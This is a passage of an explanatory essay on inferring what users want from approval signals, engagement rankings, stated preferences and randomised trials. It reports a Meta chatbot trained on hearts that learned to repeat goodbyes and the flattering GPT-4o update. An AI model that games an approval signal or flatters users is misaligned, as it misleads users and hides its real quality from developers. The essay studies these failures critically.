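Users often leave a heart as they finish a conversation. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to receive one. The version of the model with the highest weight on hearts sometimes said goodbye several times in a row to a user who had typed gibberish. Someone who leaves a heart on a farewell may be thanking the model for the whole conversation, but the reward model attributes the heart to the last reply.

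Hearts also seem to be poor evidence that a reply is accurate. The reward model was bad at distinguishing factual replies from false ones, and it sometimes penalised the chatbot for correctly refusing requests. The largest gains in hearts came in role-playing, relationship support and casual companionship.

Han and colleagues chose hearts partly because people who leave more of them are more likely to keep using Meta AI. Users whose share of hearts was 10 percentage points higher on the first day had 8% higher odds of being active in the second week. Han and colleagues controlled for some other differences, such as the number of prompts on the first day. But people who already like chatbots may both leave more hearts and stay longer, so this does not show that training a chatbot to earn hearts makes people stay.

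### Engagement and considered preferences in feeds

Social media companies usually rank posts by how likely a user is to engage with them, for example by replying, sharing or watching. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) argue that ranking posts this way can fail users even when a company cares only about their welfare. They compare the company to a party host whose guest has eaten nearly all the crisps. The guest may want more, or may hope the host will move the bowl away.

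Their model divides a user into an impulsive "system 1" and a forward-looking "system 2". After each post, system 1 moves on to the next one automatically with probability p. Otherwise system 2 decides whether to leave. System 2 gains v from an average post while it remains interested, and it stays interested after each post with probability q. Each post also costs W, the value of what the user could be doing instead. If the user opens the app, the average results are:

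net value = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

posts viewed = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

In both formulas, the first term covers the time when system 2 is interested and the second covers the time when only system 1 keeps the user there. System 2 also decides whether to open the app at all, and won't do so if the expected net value is negative. With v = 2 and W = 1, the model gives:

| Content | p | q | Posts viewed | Net value |
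|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Original | 0 | 0.8 | 5 | 5 |
| Interesting for longer | 0 | 0.875 | 8 | 8 |
| Harder to stop viewing | 0.75 | 0.8 | 8 | 2 |
| Much harder to stop viewing | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |

A company that saw sessions grow from five posts to eight could not tell whether their value to the user had risen to 8 or fallen to 2. If it kept making the original content harder to stop viewing, sessions would reach ten posts just as their value fell to zero. Beyond that point, the user would abruptly stop opening the app.

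Content that is hard to stop viewing can also be more enjoyable, so reducing p is not always an improvement. Kleinberg and colleagues treat system 2's preferences as the user's actual ones. This is plausible for someone who regrets an evening of scrolling, but it is a normative assumption of the kind Armstrong and Mindermann described, and data on session lengths cannot justify it.

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, compared engagement with stated preferences on Twitter. For each of 806 users, they collected the first ten tweets from Twitter's engagement-based ranking and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. They then asked whether the user wanted to see tweets like each one.

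Users rated the engagement-ranked tweets slightly higher overall, by 0.06 standard deviations, but rated the political ones 0.18 standard deviations lower. The engagement ranking also selected tweets that expressed more anger and more hostility towards the reader's political opponents. Yet Twitter had found in its own experiments that people spend more time on the platform when it uses this ranking.

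Stated preferences have problems too. Milli and colleagues re-ranked each person's roughly 20 tweets by that person's answers and kept the top ten. The new feed was less angry and less partisan than the engagement-based one, mainly because it contained fewer tweets from political opponents. But it contained about as much hostility towards those opponents. The researchers asked only about individual tweets, and judging a whole feed is a different choice. Someone could say no to every tweet from the other side and still not want a feed that left that side out.

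More recent work has compared feeds with people's general values. Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) describes a study of 715 users of X (formerly Twitter). Ziv Epstein, Michael Bernstein and colleagues surveyed the users about 19 basic values, then examined the values expressed in posts from accounts they followed and in posts X's algorithm selected. The algorithm was more likely to amplify posts that conflicted with a user's values. But posts from followed accounts reflected those values, according to 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds*.

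The disagreement here is between two actions, following an account and replying to a post, so it is not simply between what people do and what they say. The algorithm counts a reply as engagement whether the user is praising the post or attacking it. To the user, praising and attacking are different options, and an observer could tell them apart by reading the reply.

Another approach is to ask users which values they want their feed to express. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) describes controls that let users weight each value. In experiments with 141 and 250 participants, users could produce feeds that reflected their chosen values and differed substantially from engagement-based feeds.

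### What randomised trials can add

Logs contain only people's responses to what a system showed them. A developer can learn about other options by sometimes showing them at random. Cursor could display one in every 100 of the suggestions that Tab would normally withhold, and measure how often programmers accept them. Google could suggest the back road to a random half of the drivers it would normally send along the main road. If drivers tried the back road and then returned to the main road, that would be much better evidence that they disliked the back road than if they had never used the back road.

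Trials can also show whether a system changes the people it learns from. Science Media Centre Spain (2025) reports on a ten-day experiment with 1,256 volunteers on X during the 2024 US presidential campaign. Researchers used a browser extension to vary how much anti-democratic and hostile partisan content appeared in people's feeds. Seeing more of this content increased polarisation, and seeing less reduced it. An earlier study of Facebook and Instagram, conducted with and funded by Meta, had found no such relationship. If the newer result is right, what people click on next week depends partly on what the feed shows them today. Researchers could not establish this from ordinary logs, because people who are already hostile may also see more hostile content.

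However, a trial measures only the outcomes its designers choose. OpenAI tested its GPT-4o update on a small number of users before release, and they seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and released the update because of the users' response. Meta's trial also favoured the version that said goodbye too often, when judged by hearts alone. Randomisation made the comparison between versions fair, but it did not make approval a good measure of what users wanted.

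A short trial can also miss changes that happen slowly or affect everyone. Milli and colleagues point out that an engagement-based algorithm influences which accounts people follow, and so eventually changes their chronological feeds too. It may also encourage people to write angrier posts. A company that randomly gave half its users a new ranking might not detect this change in posts, because both halves would read posts by the same writers.
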